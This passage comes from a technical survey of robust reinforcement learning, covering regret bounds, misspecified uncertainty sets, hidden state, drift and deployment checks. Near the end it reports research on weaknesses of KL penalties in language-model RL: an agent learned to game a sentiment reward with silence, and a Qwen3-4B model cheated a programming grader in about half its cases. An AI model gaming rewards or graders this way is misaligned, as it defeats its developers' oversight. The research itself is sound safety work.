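with a lower bound of the same order. For KL sets, the bound has an additional factor $e^{H^2}$, which is already about 70 billion for five steps, and the analysis assumes a minimum transition probability.

The chi-squared result conflicts with the finding of He and colleagues that rare states can make learning exponentially hard, and a chain of coin flips supports their view. A chi-squared ball of radius 1 around a fair coin includes a coin that always lands heads, because

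$$\frac{(1-\frac12)^2}{\frac12}+\frac{(0-\frac12)^2}{\frac12}=1 .$$

Suppose each of $m$ states in a chain leads to the next with probability $1/2$ and otherwise to an exit that gives a reward of 1 per step until the episode ends. In the last state, one of two actions gives a single reward of 1 and the other gives none. The exit always yields more reward than continuing, so under the worst model the agent moves down the whole chain with certainty. In training, the agent reaches the end on average once in $2^m$ episodes.

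With $m=60$, that is about $10^{18}$ episodes. Until then the learner must guess the right action, and in at least one of the two possible cases it loses at least 1/2 per episode on average. The reported bound grows only polynomially with $m$, so it cannot hold for this chain.

The lower-bound example of Ghosh and colleagues shifts only one transition, which accounts for the factor $\sqrt{1+\rho}$. In a chain, such shifts multiply. At $\rho=0.1$, the adversary can raise a transition's probability from 0.91 to 1, and with 100 such transitions in a row, training reaches the end only about once in 14,000 episodes. Sharing the training environment's transitions therefore keeps the ratio finite in a finite problem, but not necessarily small.

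Lu and colleagues also study sets that share the training transitions. They prove that learning is efficient if no next-state probability can be more than $1/\rho'$ times its training value and the discount factor is at most $\rho'$. Discounting then offsets the growth in the visitation ratio, as it does with a fail state.

Ghosh and colleagues compared their method with ORBIT and a standard non-robust learner on Frozen Lake and on a gambling problem with biased coin flips. Over ten runs, their method had lower robust regret and needed fewer episodes to reach a given accuracy, and its advantage in data grew with episode length. These results support the algorithm on those two tasks but do not establish a bound for every environment.

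### Large state spaces and finite sets of candidates

Count-based methods are impractical if the agent rarely revisits a state. Ghosh, Atia and Wang proposed RFL-$\phi$ in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (December 2025). It starts with a set of candidate value functions, such as those a neural network can represent. In each episode, the agent follows the candidate that predicts the highest worst-case return from the starting state. It then discards the candidates that violate the robust Bellman equation on the data by much more than the best one does. A second set of functions approximates the adversary's choice for all states and actions together, so the agent need not solve a separate minimisation for each state-action pair.

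The regret depends on the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension $d$. This is the length of the longest sequence of situations in which each new one can expose a substantial error that the earlier ones missed. For total variation, the number of episodes needed is of order

$$\frac{H^4\min(H,1/\rho)^2\,d\,L}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $L$ is the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, with smaller terms omitted. Neither the number of states nor the number of actions appears. The theory assumes that applying the robust Bellman equation to any candidate gives another candidate, and that every plausible model uses only transitions possible in training. For total variation, the latter requires a further condition. The coin-flip chain satisfies the shared-transition requirement, so it also conflicts with the polynomial bound that the paper derives for chi-squared sets in small state spaces.

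The learner can apply the same elimination idea to a finite list of candidate models by keeping those that fit the training data well. But elimination requires data on which the candidates disagree. If the list consists of the two versions of the two-state example, no amount of training can eliminate either.

The policy the agent follows also determines how fast the list shrinks. Suppose the machine operator knows that either model A or model B is true. The robust policy is to run the machine slowly, which is safe in both models and so never reveals which is true. Starting from even odds, it takes roughly 100 running periods at standard speed to make one model 20 times as likely as the other, but only about three at full speed. A machine survives three periods at full speed with probability 0.729 in model A and 0.008 in model B, so its survival multiplies the odds in favour of A by 91.

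If the benchmark is the robust policy for the original set, an operator who always runs slowly has zero robust online regret and never learns. With 100 machines, testing one at full speed lowers that machine's expected return by 5.12 if B is true. If A is true and the test rules out B, each later machine gains 11.05. A planner who wants these gains has to explicitly reward narrowing the set.

Elimination reduces only the estimation error, so the learner must keep any allowance for a changed environment.

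### The flawed 2022 result and what replaces it

Dong and colleagues reported what would have been the first square-root regret bound for this problem. Up to logarithmic factors, they claimed regret of order $SH^2\sqrt{AK}$ for (s,a)-rectangular sets based on the L1 distance and $SA^2H^2\sqrt K$ for s-rectangular sets. They assumed that every transition has positive probability in training, and described this assumption as mostly a technical convenience.

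Lu and colleagues have since reported that the argument misuses one of its lemmas, which they say invalidates the claimed regret. A second group, He and colleagues, found essential flaws in the proofs of two lemmas in a 2024 version.

No proof could establish the claim in general. In one version of the two-state example, the bad state is reachable with probability $2^{-H}$, so every transition can have positive probability. Regret then grows linearly until $K$ is of order $2^H$, while the claimed bound is polynomial in $H$. With 60 steps and the earlier values of $p$, $q$ and $\rho$, the lower bound on regret grows by 1.2 per episode. If the constants are 1, it exceeds the claimed bound after about 70 million episodes, long before the learner is likely to have seen the bad state.

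The table lists the results that now cover the problem, without logarithmic factors and with $\rho$ measured in each set's own distance.

| Source | Method | Set | Main condition | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Any learner | Total variation | None | At least order $\rho HK$ in the worst case |
| Lu and colleagues | OPROVI-TV | Total variation | Lowest worst-case value is zero | $\sqrt{\min(H,1/\rho)H^2SAK}$ |
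| He and colleagues | ORBIT | Total variation | Bounded $C$ | $\sqrt{CS^3AH^4K}$ |
| He and colleagues | ORBIT | Chi-squared | Bounded $C$ | $(1+\sqrt\rho)\sqrt{CS^3AH^4K}$ |
| He and colleagues | ORBIT | KL | Bounded $C$, minimum probability $p_{\min}$ | $\big(1+\frac{H\sqrt S}{\rho\,p_{\min}}\big)\sqrt{CSAH^2K}$ |
| Ghosh and colleagues | RVI-$\chi^2$ | Chi-squared | None stated | $\sqrt{H^4(1+\rho)SAK}$, contradicted by the coin-flip chain |
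| Ghosh and colleagues | RVI-KL | KL | Minimum probability $p_{\min}$ | $\frac{e^{H^2}}{\rho}\sqrt{H^4SAK/p_{\min}}$ |
| Ghosh and colleagues | RFL-$\phi$ | Total variation | Shared transitions, suitable function classes | $H^2\min(H,1/\rho)\sqrt{dLK}$ |

The conditions lead to very different upper bounds on the number of episodes needed. With 50 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, a total variation radius of 0.1, a permitted error of 0.5 and all hidden constants set to 1, the bound is about 3.2 million episodes for OPROVI-TV. It is about 3.2 trillion for ORBIT if $C=10$, and about 2.6 trillion for RFL-$\phi$ if it has to represent every possible value table. Much of the difference may come from the proofs, since the lower bound of He and colleagues shows only that the factor $C$ is necessary. An operator whose task has a genuine fail state should still use that fact, because it removes the need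 to learn about the states to which the adversary would otherwise send the agent.

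## What fails when the set, the model or the reference is wrong

The guarantees in the earlier sections assume that the plausible set contains the true model, that the states record everything that matters and that the reference policy is the one the operator trusts. Operators can rarely verify all of this, and small violations can cause a large loss of reward if the horizon is long.

### A true model just outside the set

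Suppose the true model $P^*$ is not in the set, but some model $\tilde P$ in the set is within L1 distance $\eta$ of it at every state and action. The planner chose a policy $\pi$ that gains at least $m\ge0$ over the reference in every model in the set, including $\tilde P$.

By the argument in the section on building the set, replacing $\tilde P$ with $P^*$ changes the return of any single policy by at most $\gamma\eta R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. The change can lower the return of $\pi$ and raise that of the reference, so

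$$R(\pi,P^*)-R(\pi_{\text{ref}},P^*)\;\ge\;m-\frac{2\gamma\eta R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.95$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\eta=0.01$, each return can shift by up to 3.8. A policy with $m=0$ can therefore return up to 7.6 less than the reference, where returns range from $-20$ to 20. With $\gamma=0.99$, the same $\eta$ allows a loss of 198 where returns range from $-100$ to 100, so the guarantee rules out almost no loss.

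Real losses can come close to this bound. Suppose a machine earns 1 per period while it runs and loses 1 per period once it has broken. In the planner's model, the reference speed and a new speed each break the machine with probability 0.005 per period, so both have an estimated return of 16.5. In fact, the reference speed never breaks the machine and the new speed breaks it with probability 0.01. The model's error is 0.01 in L1 distance for each speed. Because the estimates are equal, the planner may pick the new speed, which returns 13.6 instead of 20, a loss of 6.4.

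Widening every radius by $\eta$ restores the guarantee, but the operator seldom knows $\eta$. Per-episode mixing scales the loss by $\lambda$ whether or not $\eta$ is known. With $\lambda=0.25$, the largest loss falls from 7.6 to 1.9. Mixing also gives the operator two groups of episodes to compare. If returns have a standard deviation of 10, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level detects a loss of 7.6 with 80 per cent power after roughly 60 episodes. An operator who adopts the new policy outright can compare it only with old records, and conditions may have changed since those were collected.

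### Errors that occur together

Rectangular sets can be too conservative, so planners look for smaller ones. A smaller set relies on an assumption about how errors combine, and that assumption can be wrong.

Grand-Clément describes a family of sets, named after the saying that lightning does not strike twice, which limit how many states may deviate from the nominal model. Suppose a delivery route has ten steps. Each step succeeds with probability 0.95 normally and 0.85 when something goes wrong, which happens 10 per cent of the time. If at most two steps can go wrong on the same day, the worst-case probability of arriving is $0.95^8\times0.85^2=0.48$, so the planner prefers this route to one that succeeds with probability 0.45.

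If the ten steps go wrong independently, more than two go wrong on 7 per cent of days. If bad weather affects all ten at once, every step goes wrong on 10 per cent of days, and the probability of arriving on those days is $0.85^{10}=0.20$. Each step goes wrong equally often in both cases, so we cannot distinguish them using separate counts for each step. A rectangular set would have included the bad-weather case.

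The opposite mistake is to assume a link that does not exist. In the example of the courier's two bridges, the wind helped on one bridge and hindered on the other, so the worst-case probability of arriving was 0.54. If rain can slow both bridges at once, the worst-case probability may be 0.36. A courier who still relies on the 0.54 takes the bridges, although the other route, at 0.5, is better on rainy days.

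The operator can check for common causes by grouping the records by day. If the ten steps were independent, five or more would go wrong on fewer than two days in a thousand. It also helps to compute the worst case both with the assumed links and with a rectangular set. For the bridges, 0.18 of the guarantee depends on the link between them.

### States that leave something out

More data usually make a robust planner less cautious, which is a mistake if the state description omits something important. Suppose a period at full speed heats a machine and a slow period cools it. At full speed, a hot machine breaks with probability 0.8 and a cool one never breaks. As before, full speed earns 4 per period, slow running earns 1, and $\gamma=0.9$. Nobody records the temperature, so the planner's only states are "running" and "broken".

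In the records, one in ten full-speed periods came directly after another full-speed period, so the observed breakdown frequency at full speed is 0.08. The table uses the L1 radius from the section on building the set, with two states, two speeds and $\delta=0.05$.

| Recorded full-speed periods | Highest plausible risk | Computed worst-case return at full speed | Robust choice | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
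| 25 | 0.42 | 8.4 | Slow | 10.0 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 12.3 | Full | 8.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 21.4 | Full | 8.4 |

With 25 observations the planner runs the machine slowly, which happens to be the better speed. With 100 it switches to full speed and does worse than its computed worst case. More data only make it more confident. The breakdown frequency of 0.08 is accurate for the policy that produced the records, but under constant full speed the machine is hot after the first period, so no transition model with only two states is right for both policies.

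The best policy alternates between the speeds, never breaks the machine and has a return of 25.8. The planner cannot express this policy unless it adds the previous speed to the state. With that addition, the records show that all the breakdowns followed two full-speed periods in a row.

Comparing the model's predictions with the past operator's returns would not have exposed the problem. The model's frequencies come from that operator's behaviour, so the model reproduces the operator's average returns quite well even though it merges two kinds of state.

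Sometimes the recorded history contains no trace of the missing variable. Suppose the operators watched a temperature gauge, used full speed only when the machine was cool, and never wrote the temperature down. The records then contain no breakdowns at full speed. If the temperature depends on the weather instead of on earlier speeds, the recorded variables may not reveal it, in which case adding the previous speed to the state does not help. Choosing the speed at random for some periods would reveal the risk, because the choice would no longer depend on the gauge.

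Delays are a common form of hidden state in robotics. If a robot executes each command a few steps late, its next position depends on pending commands, which its state description usually omits. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested delays in *RobustRLlib*, a software library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning. Delays lowered a simulated hopping robot's score by about two thirds, because a late correction makes it fall. The operator can add recent actions to the state if the delay is known, or use a policy with memory, as in the extension of SPIBB to partly observed environments.

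### Model classes and adversaries that are too weak

ARMOR chooses its worst-case model from a class that is assumed to contain the true model. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe how the proofs change if the class contains only an approximation of it. The learned policy can then do worse than the reference by an amount that depends on the approximation error, as in the bound above. The limit $\alpha$ on how badly a model may fit the data must also increase, or the set may exclude the good approximation.

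A model with small errors in its probabilities can fit the data very badly. Suppose a model gives probability zero to a transition that occurs with probability 0.005, and is otherwise as accurate as possible. Its L1 error is only 0.01. But the transition has a 0.993 probability of appearing at least once in 1,000 observations, and a single appearance gives the model a likelihood of zero. The data then exclude the model, even if every remaining model is worse for planning. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore suggest measuring misspecification by differences in log-probability, or smoothing the likelihood so that no transition has probability zero.

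The policy class can also be too small. The two-line proof compares the chosen policy with the reference, so the learner must be able to represent the reference. If it can only approximate the reference, the possible loss grows by however much worse the approximation performs than the reference. In ARMOR's experiments, the policy avoided this problem by learning a correction to the reference's action, since a correction of zero reproduces the reference exactly.

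A policy cover can make errors in the model class less harmful. If the data come from ten policies in equal shares, a model's average error along the path of any of them is at most ten times its average error on the data. A model with an average L1 error of 0.001 on the data therefore has an average error of at most 0.01 along each policy's path, and its estimates of these policies' returns are wrong by at most 3.8 in the example with $\gamma=0.95$. The bound still holds if the model has large errors in a few rarely visited states. It does not apply to a policy that goes where none of the ten did, and collecting more data does not remove the error that comes from the model class.

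Even with a correct model class, the adversary may fail to find the worst model. Let $f(\pi)$ be the true smallest gain of a policy over the reference, and suppose the adversary's answer $\hat f(\pi)$ is too high by at most $g$. The reference has a gain of zero over itself in every model, so the planner's chosen policy has $\hat f(\pi)\ge0$. Therefore $f(\pi)\ge-g$, which means the policy can fall short of the reference by at most $g$. In the machine example with models A and B, an adversary that finds only model A returns a gain of 7.26 for switching from standard to full speed, although the switch loses 4.74 in model B.

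Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that such errors are hard to rule out with neural networks. Herremans and colleagues found that their adversary always converged within one to three search steps, but it may have converged to a local worst case. An adversary that picks from an ensemble is also limited to the ensemble's members. If the five members were independent draws from a posterior, the lowest of their five returns would on average be only at the 17th percentile, and the planner then optimises against those same five models.

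The operator can test a finished policy by holding it fixed and training new adversaries against it, from several starting points and for longer than before. If one of them finds a lower gain, the difference shows how much the original adversary missed. If none does, that proves little, since the new adversaries may share the original's weakness.

An adversary can also have too much freedom. If ARMOR puts no weight on fitting the data, the adversary can choose any transitions, and the learner's best response is to imitate the reference. An operator who sees no improvement over the reference should therefore check how well the adversary's models fit the data before concluding that none is possible.

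### Transitions that change

All the radii based on counts assume that the environment stays the same while the data accumulate. Suppose instead that the next-state distribution drifts by up to $v$ in L1 distance between one observation and the next. The average of the last $N$ observations then lags behind the current distribution by up to about $vN/2$, and an honest radius is

$$\frac{vN}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{2L}{N}},\qquad L=\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}.$$

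With ten states, four actions, $\delta=0.05$ and $v=0.0001$, the radius is smallest at about 1,400 observations, where it equals 0.21. A planner who uses the last 10,000 observations and ignores the drift would report a radius of 0.05, although the drift alone can cause an error of 0.5. The planner should therefore give old data less weight or drop it. Even then, no amount of data will make the set as small as it could become in a stable environment.

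Corrupted records need a similar correction. If at most $c$ of $N$ observations are false, they shift the observed frequencies by at most $2c/N$ in L1 distance. With 1,000 observations, up to 50 of them false, the planner should add 0.1 to the radius of 0.165.

Corruption during online learning can cause regret that no algorithm can avoid. Suppose one of two actions leads to a rewarding state with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, and the rewarding state gives a reward of 1 in each of the remaining $H$ steps. An adversary can set both probabilities to 0.5, which changes each distribution by 0.5 in $\ell_1$ distance. If the largest change in each episode, summed over episodes, can be at most $C$, the adversary can do this for $2C$ episodes.

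During this time the data are the same whichever action is better, so in at least one of the two cases the learner chooses the wrong action at least half the time on average. Each wrong choice adds $H/2$ to the regret in the uncorrupted model, which is therefore at least $HC/2$, or 1,000 when $H=20$ and $C=100$. Regret must therefore grow at least in proportion to the total corruption.

### Detecting adversarial states

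*Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Lim, Xu and Mannor, 2013) studies a learner in an environment where some transitions are adversarial. Each state-action pair has a known set of possible next-state distributions. For most pairs the true distribution is fixed, but for some an adversary may choose a new one from the set on every visit. The learner sees only the next state and does not know which pairs are adversarial.

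Lim and colleagues report that Yu and Mannor showed in 2009 that small changes in transition probabilities can cause large regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight. The average regret need not vanish even if the rules restrict the adversary. Lim and colleagues therefore use a weaker standard, the worst-case return of a planner who knows which state-action pairs are adversarial and the true distributions for the rest.

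Treating every pair as ordinary fails even by this standard. In their example, the learner can choose a safe action or one of two risky ones. The average rewards here are ours, for illustration. The safe action earns 5 per step, and each risky action passes through an adversarial state to either a good region that earns 6 or a bad one that earns 2.5. In the first phase, the learner takes each risky action $T$ times, and the adversary always sends it to the good region. The learner then takes the first risky action another $T$ times, but the adversary now sends it to the bad region each time.

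The learner has now earned $14.5T$, while the safe action would have earned $15T$. It keeps taking the risky action because it still estimates that action's value at 5.125. In the hostile phase, the risky action leads through the second adversarial state. The learner averages that state's recent bad outcomes with its earlier good ones to get 4.25, then averages 4.25 with the 6 from the friendly phase. The estimate is wrong because the learner treats the two states as independent, although they turned hostile together.

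The algorithm of Lim and colleagues, OLRM, starts by treating every pair as ordinary and plans optimistically. After each visit, it compares the values it predicted with the values of the states it actually reached. If the learner has visited a pair $n$ times, the test fails when

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\hat P_j\hat V_j-\hat V_j(s'_j)\Big)\;>\;5H\sqrt{nS\log\frac{4SAH\tau^2}{\delta}} .$$

Here $\hat P_j\hat V_j$ is the predicted value of the next state on visit $j$, $\hat V_j(s'_j)$ is the estimated value of the state reached, and $\tau$ is the total number of steps so far. From then on the planner treats that pair as adversarial and uses its worst case. The test responds only to outcomes worse than predicted, so an adversary that behaves well does not trigger it.

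An ordinary pair passes with high probability because its random errors sum to order $\sqrt n$. To stay undetected, an adversary must keep its total damage below the same limit. The regret after $K$ episodes is therefore of order $SH^{3/2}\sqrt{AK}$, up to logarithmic factors, much as if every transition were ordinary.

The test is slow, however. With ten states, four actions, episodes of 20 steps, $\delta=0.05$ and 100,000 steps so far, even an adversary that causes the largest possible disappointment on every visit goes undetected for about 8,500 visits. One that causes a tenth as much disappointment per visit can go undetected for more than 850,000. An operator who cannot wait that long needs a stricter threshold, and will then sometimes mistake ordinary bad luck for an adversary.

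### A reference estimated from records

A reference policy often exists only as a record of what people did. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* sets the probability of each action to its observed frequency in that state, and uses the uniform policy in states that never occur in the data. The estimated policy then replaces the reference in SPIBB or a similar method. If that method loses at most $\zeta$ against a known reference with probability $1-\delta$, the loss against the true but unrecorded one is at most

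$$\zeta+\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3SA+4\log(1/\delta')}{2N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta-2\delta'$, where $N$ is now the number of recorded runs.

The proof splits the loss into two parts. The first is the loss against the estimated reference, which the original guarantee covers. The second is the difference in return between the estimated and the true reference. This difference depends on how much the two policies' state-action visits differ, and the proof shows that both sets of visits are close to those in the data. For the estimated policy, which is compared with the same data used to estimate it, the proof relies on an informal argument that this dependence can only bring the policy and the data closer together.

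With ten states, four actions, $\gamma=0.95$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\delta'=0.025$, the extra term is 10.4 for 1,000 runs and 1.04 for 100,000. Reducing it to 2, a tenth of the largest return, takes about 27,000 runs. SPIBB's own guarantee requires 18.3 million visits to each state-action pair for a loss of that size, so estimating the reference adds little to the data required. In experiments on random finite problems and one continuous task, using an estimated reference instead of a known one also reduced performance only slightly.

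The calculation assumes that people chose their actions using only the recorded state. Suppose two treatments each cure a different half of the patients, and doctors cure everyone by using an examination to choose the right one, but do not record its result. The records show each treatment half the time, so the estimated reference policy chooses between them at random and cures only half the patients. A new policy can then appear safe because it does better than this estimate, even though it is far worse than the doctors. More records of the same kind would not correct the error, because the recorded state leaves out the examination result.

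Before using an estimated reference policy, the operator can run it in a simulator or a small trial and compare its return with the average return in the recorded data. If it does clearly worse than the people it imitates, they probably used information that the state doesn't include.

### A learned predictor as the reference

Developers of language models often start with a model that predicts human text, then train it further by reinforcement learning with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original predictor. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty gives much weaker protection than a penalty on the divergence from the humans themselves.

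KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose a trusted person never takes a dangerous action, but a predictor trained on that person gives the action a probability of 0.001 because it has too little data to rule it out. The divergence of the person from the predictor is only 0.001, which is excellent by the usual standard. A policy that copies the predictor has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person. Over 1,000 steps, the policy takes the dangerous action at least once with probability 0.63.

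A reward-seeking policy can make matters worse by concentrating on behaviour to which the predictor gives a low but nonzero probability. If that probability is $q$, a policy that always behaves that way can have a total divergence of only $\log(1/q)$. A budget of 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) therefore lets the agent always do anything that has a probability of at least 1 in 22,000 over the whole episode under the predictor.

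Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian predictor that assigns weight to every computable explanation of the data, with more weight on shorter programs. One explanation is a program that imitates the human until some event $E$ happens and then maximises reward. If $E$ has never happened, this program has predicted the past exactly as well as one that always imitates the human, so the data do not change their relative weights. If the switching program is $\Delta$ bits longer, its weight remains at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the other program's.

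When $E$ first happens, an agent can switch to a policy with near-optimal reward for a total penalty of at most $\Delta$ bits (about 14 nats if $\Delta=20$). It can then follow that policy for the rest of its lifetime with almost no further penalty. More training data help very little, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly. This matters when the reward is flawed and a policy with near-maximal reward would be harmful, which is when operators most want the penalty to work.

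In the experiment, an agent played a teacher talking to a student. The language model Mixtral served as both the student and the reference policy, and a second model rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Episodes had 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. The agent learned to say nothing, because silence tended to produce empty replies, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. It used most of the budget on its first few silences, after which Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence.

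The agent could make silence the norm with a budget of 20 nats, but succeeded only partly with 10. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained Mixtral's conversations to those of the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time, and to those of the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty messages stayed the same or rose. A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens is only 0.04 nats per token, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to look at the total.

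The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can move a predictor into a simple pattern with little penalty. But in the theory, near-optimal behaviour is simple because it is near-optimal, while the silence seen in the experiment is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues also note that real networks are far from ideal Bayesian predictors.

In the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a commenter suggested that a penalty for deviating from the true trusted policy should work, but agreed that nobody can implement one. Switching to another distance does not solve the problem either. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, only actions that are optimal for the flawed reward become more likely, even if the reference policy is perfect. Mixing with a reward-maximising policy has the same weakness, so that policy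 needs a small weight.

Cohen and colleagues propose to make the reference pessimistic. Their reference is an imitator that keeps a set of predictors that the data support and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one predictor gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives each action 0.5, the imitator takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks a human for help. If the set contains the true human policy, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. Any policy within $b$ nats of the imitator is then also within $b$ nats of the human.

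This is worst-case planning applied to the reference instead of the transition model, and it also depends on the set containing the truth. The requests for help become rare over time. But the exact method cannot be computed, nobody had a practical version to test, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend an ordinary ensemble where a catastrophe is possible. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit a system more capable than humans. People can often recognise a good result without being able to produce it, so a rule against unfamiliar actions will also exclude some good ones.

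*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a KL penalty toward the reference policy helped a great deal with an ordinary learned reward, which tends to overrate unfamiliar answers. With a reward model trained to be pessimistic about such answers, the policy did better without the penalty. Correcting the reward can therefore reduce the need to keep the policy close to the reference.

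*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a grader that the model could cheat. Without a KL penalty, the model cheated in 49.8 per cent of cases under the training prompt. A heavier penalty suppressed the cheating, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's, so most of the benefit of training was lost. In this test, the penalty worked mainly by keeping the model close to its starting point, and fixed mixing is conservative in the same way.

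### Tests with unfamiliar disturbances

Good results under training conditions are weak evidence of robustness. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) tested robots on four handling tasks, with 15 trials per method and task under disturbances such as moving an object mid-attempt. One method, which learns from human corrections, closed a rubbish bin in 93 per cent of trials under the original conditions and in 7 per cent with disturbances. It was not a worst-case method, so the test shows how large the problem is more than how well any solution works.

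Chen and colleagues ran a much broader comparison of robust methods. They trained 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms, froze the policies and tested them under 220 kinds of disturbance, with five training seeds and 20 episodes for each condition. The robust methods scored 10.3 points higher on average under the mildest quarter of disturbances but only 5.1 points higher under the most severe, where both groups scored lower. The robust methods therefore lose about half of their advantage where operators need it most. Part of the difference also reflects the underlying learning algorithms, which were not equally strong.

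The disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. A method that varied physical properties such as friction during training did best under changed physics, as intended, but also under delays. Another, trained against false sensor readings, also led when the disturbance affected the robot's actions. Online methods usually improved more on their standard versions than methods that learned from fixed data, perhaps because that data did not cover the disturbances.

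Combined disturbances did more harm than any single one. Chen and colleagues exposed the strongest online method and the strongest offline one to several disturbances at once, such as changed physics, weaker motors and delays. Both scored less than half of what they had in the original environment. A set built for one kind of error at a time leaves out such combinations, just as the delivery planner's set left out bad weather.

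A policy can also earn a high return while violating a limit on its behaviour. In a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, a method with randomised physics and one with an explicit safety penalty both achieved 99.6 per cent performance. The first kept joint movement within its limit in none of its episodes, and the second did so in 84 per cent. An operator who cares about such limits has to measure compliance with them separately from return.

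### Checks before deployment

Four checks on the records and the finished policy can expose many of these failures.

1. Held-out likelihood. Fit the model to the earlier part of the records and compute the log-likelihood of the later part. Then add other recorded information to the state, such as the previous action or the time of day, and repeat. For the machine that heats up, adding the previous speed raises the log-likelihood of 100 full-speed periods by 22.9. A clear rise means that the state leaves out something that matters. Splitting the records by date instead of at random helps to reveal drift.

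2. Coverage of the set. Estimate the transition frequencies separately from two halves of the records and compare them. With ten states, four actions and 1,000 observations of each pair in each half, both radii are 0.165. The two estimates for a pair should therefore differ by at most 0.33 in L1 distance, and the probability that any pair exceeds this by chance is at most 0.1. A larger difference suggests drift, corruption or a hidden variable. This check cannot cover pairs that are missing from the records, so the operator should list them and estimate how often the new policy would reach them.

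3. Return against radius. Compute policies for several radii and test each one in simulators with disturbances that the set does not include, both singly and in combination. If return under disturbance is still rising at the largest radius, the set is probably too small. If no radius helps, it probably has the wrong shape. A good choice lies well inside a range where return hardly changes, like the one Herremans and colleagues found on Hopper.

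4. Agreement with the reference by state. For each state, multiply the new policy's distance from the reference by how often the new policy visits the state, and set the result beside the number of observations there. Large departures based on few observations need an expert's approval or a return to the reference. With a KL limit, add up the divergence over the whole episode and inspect the largest single departures, because an average per step would have hidden the teacher's first few silences.
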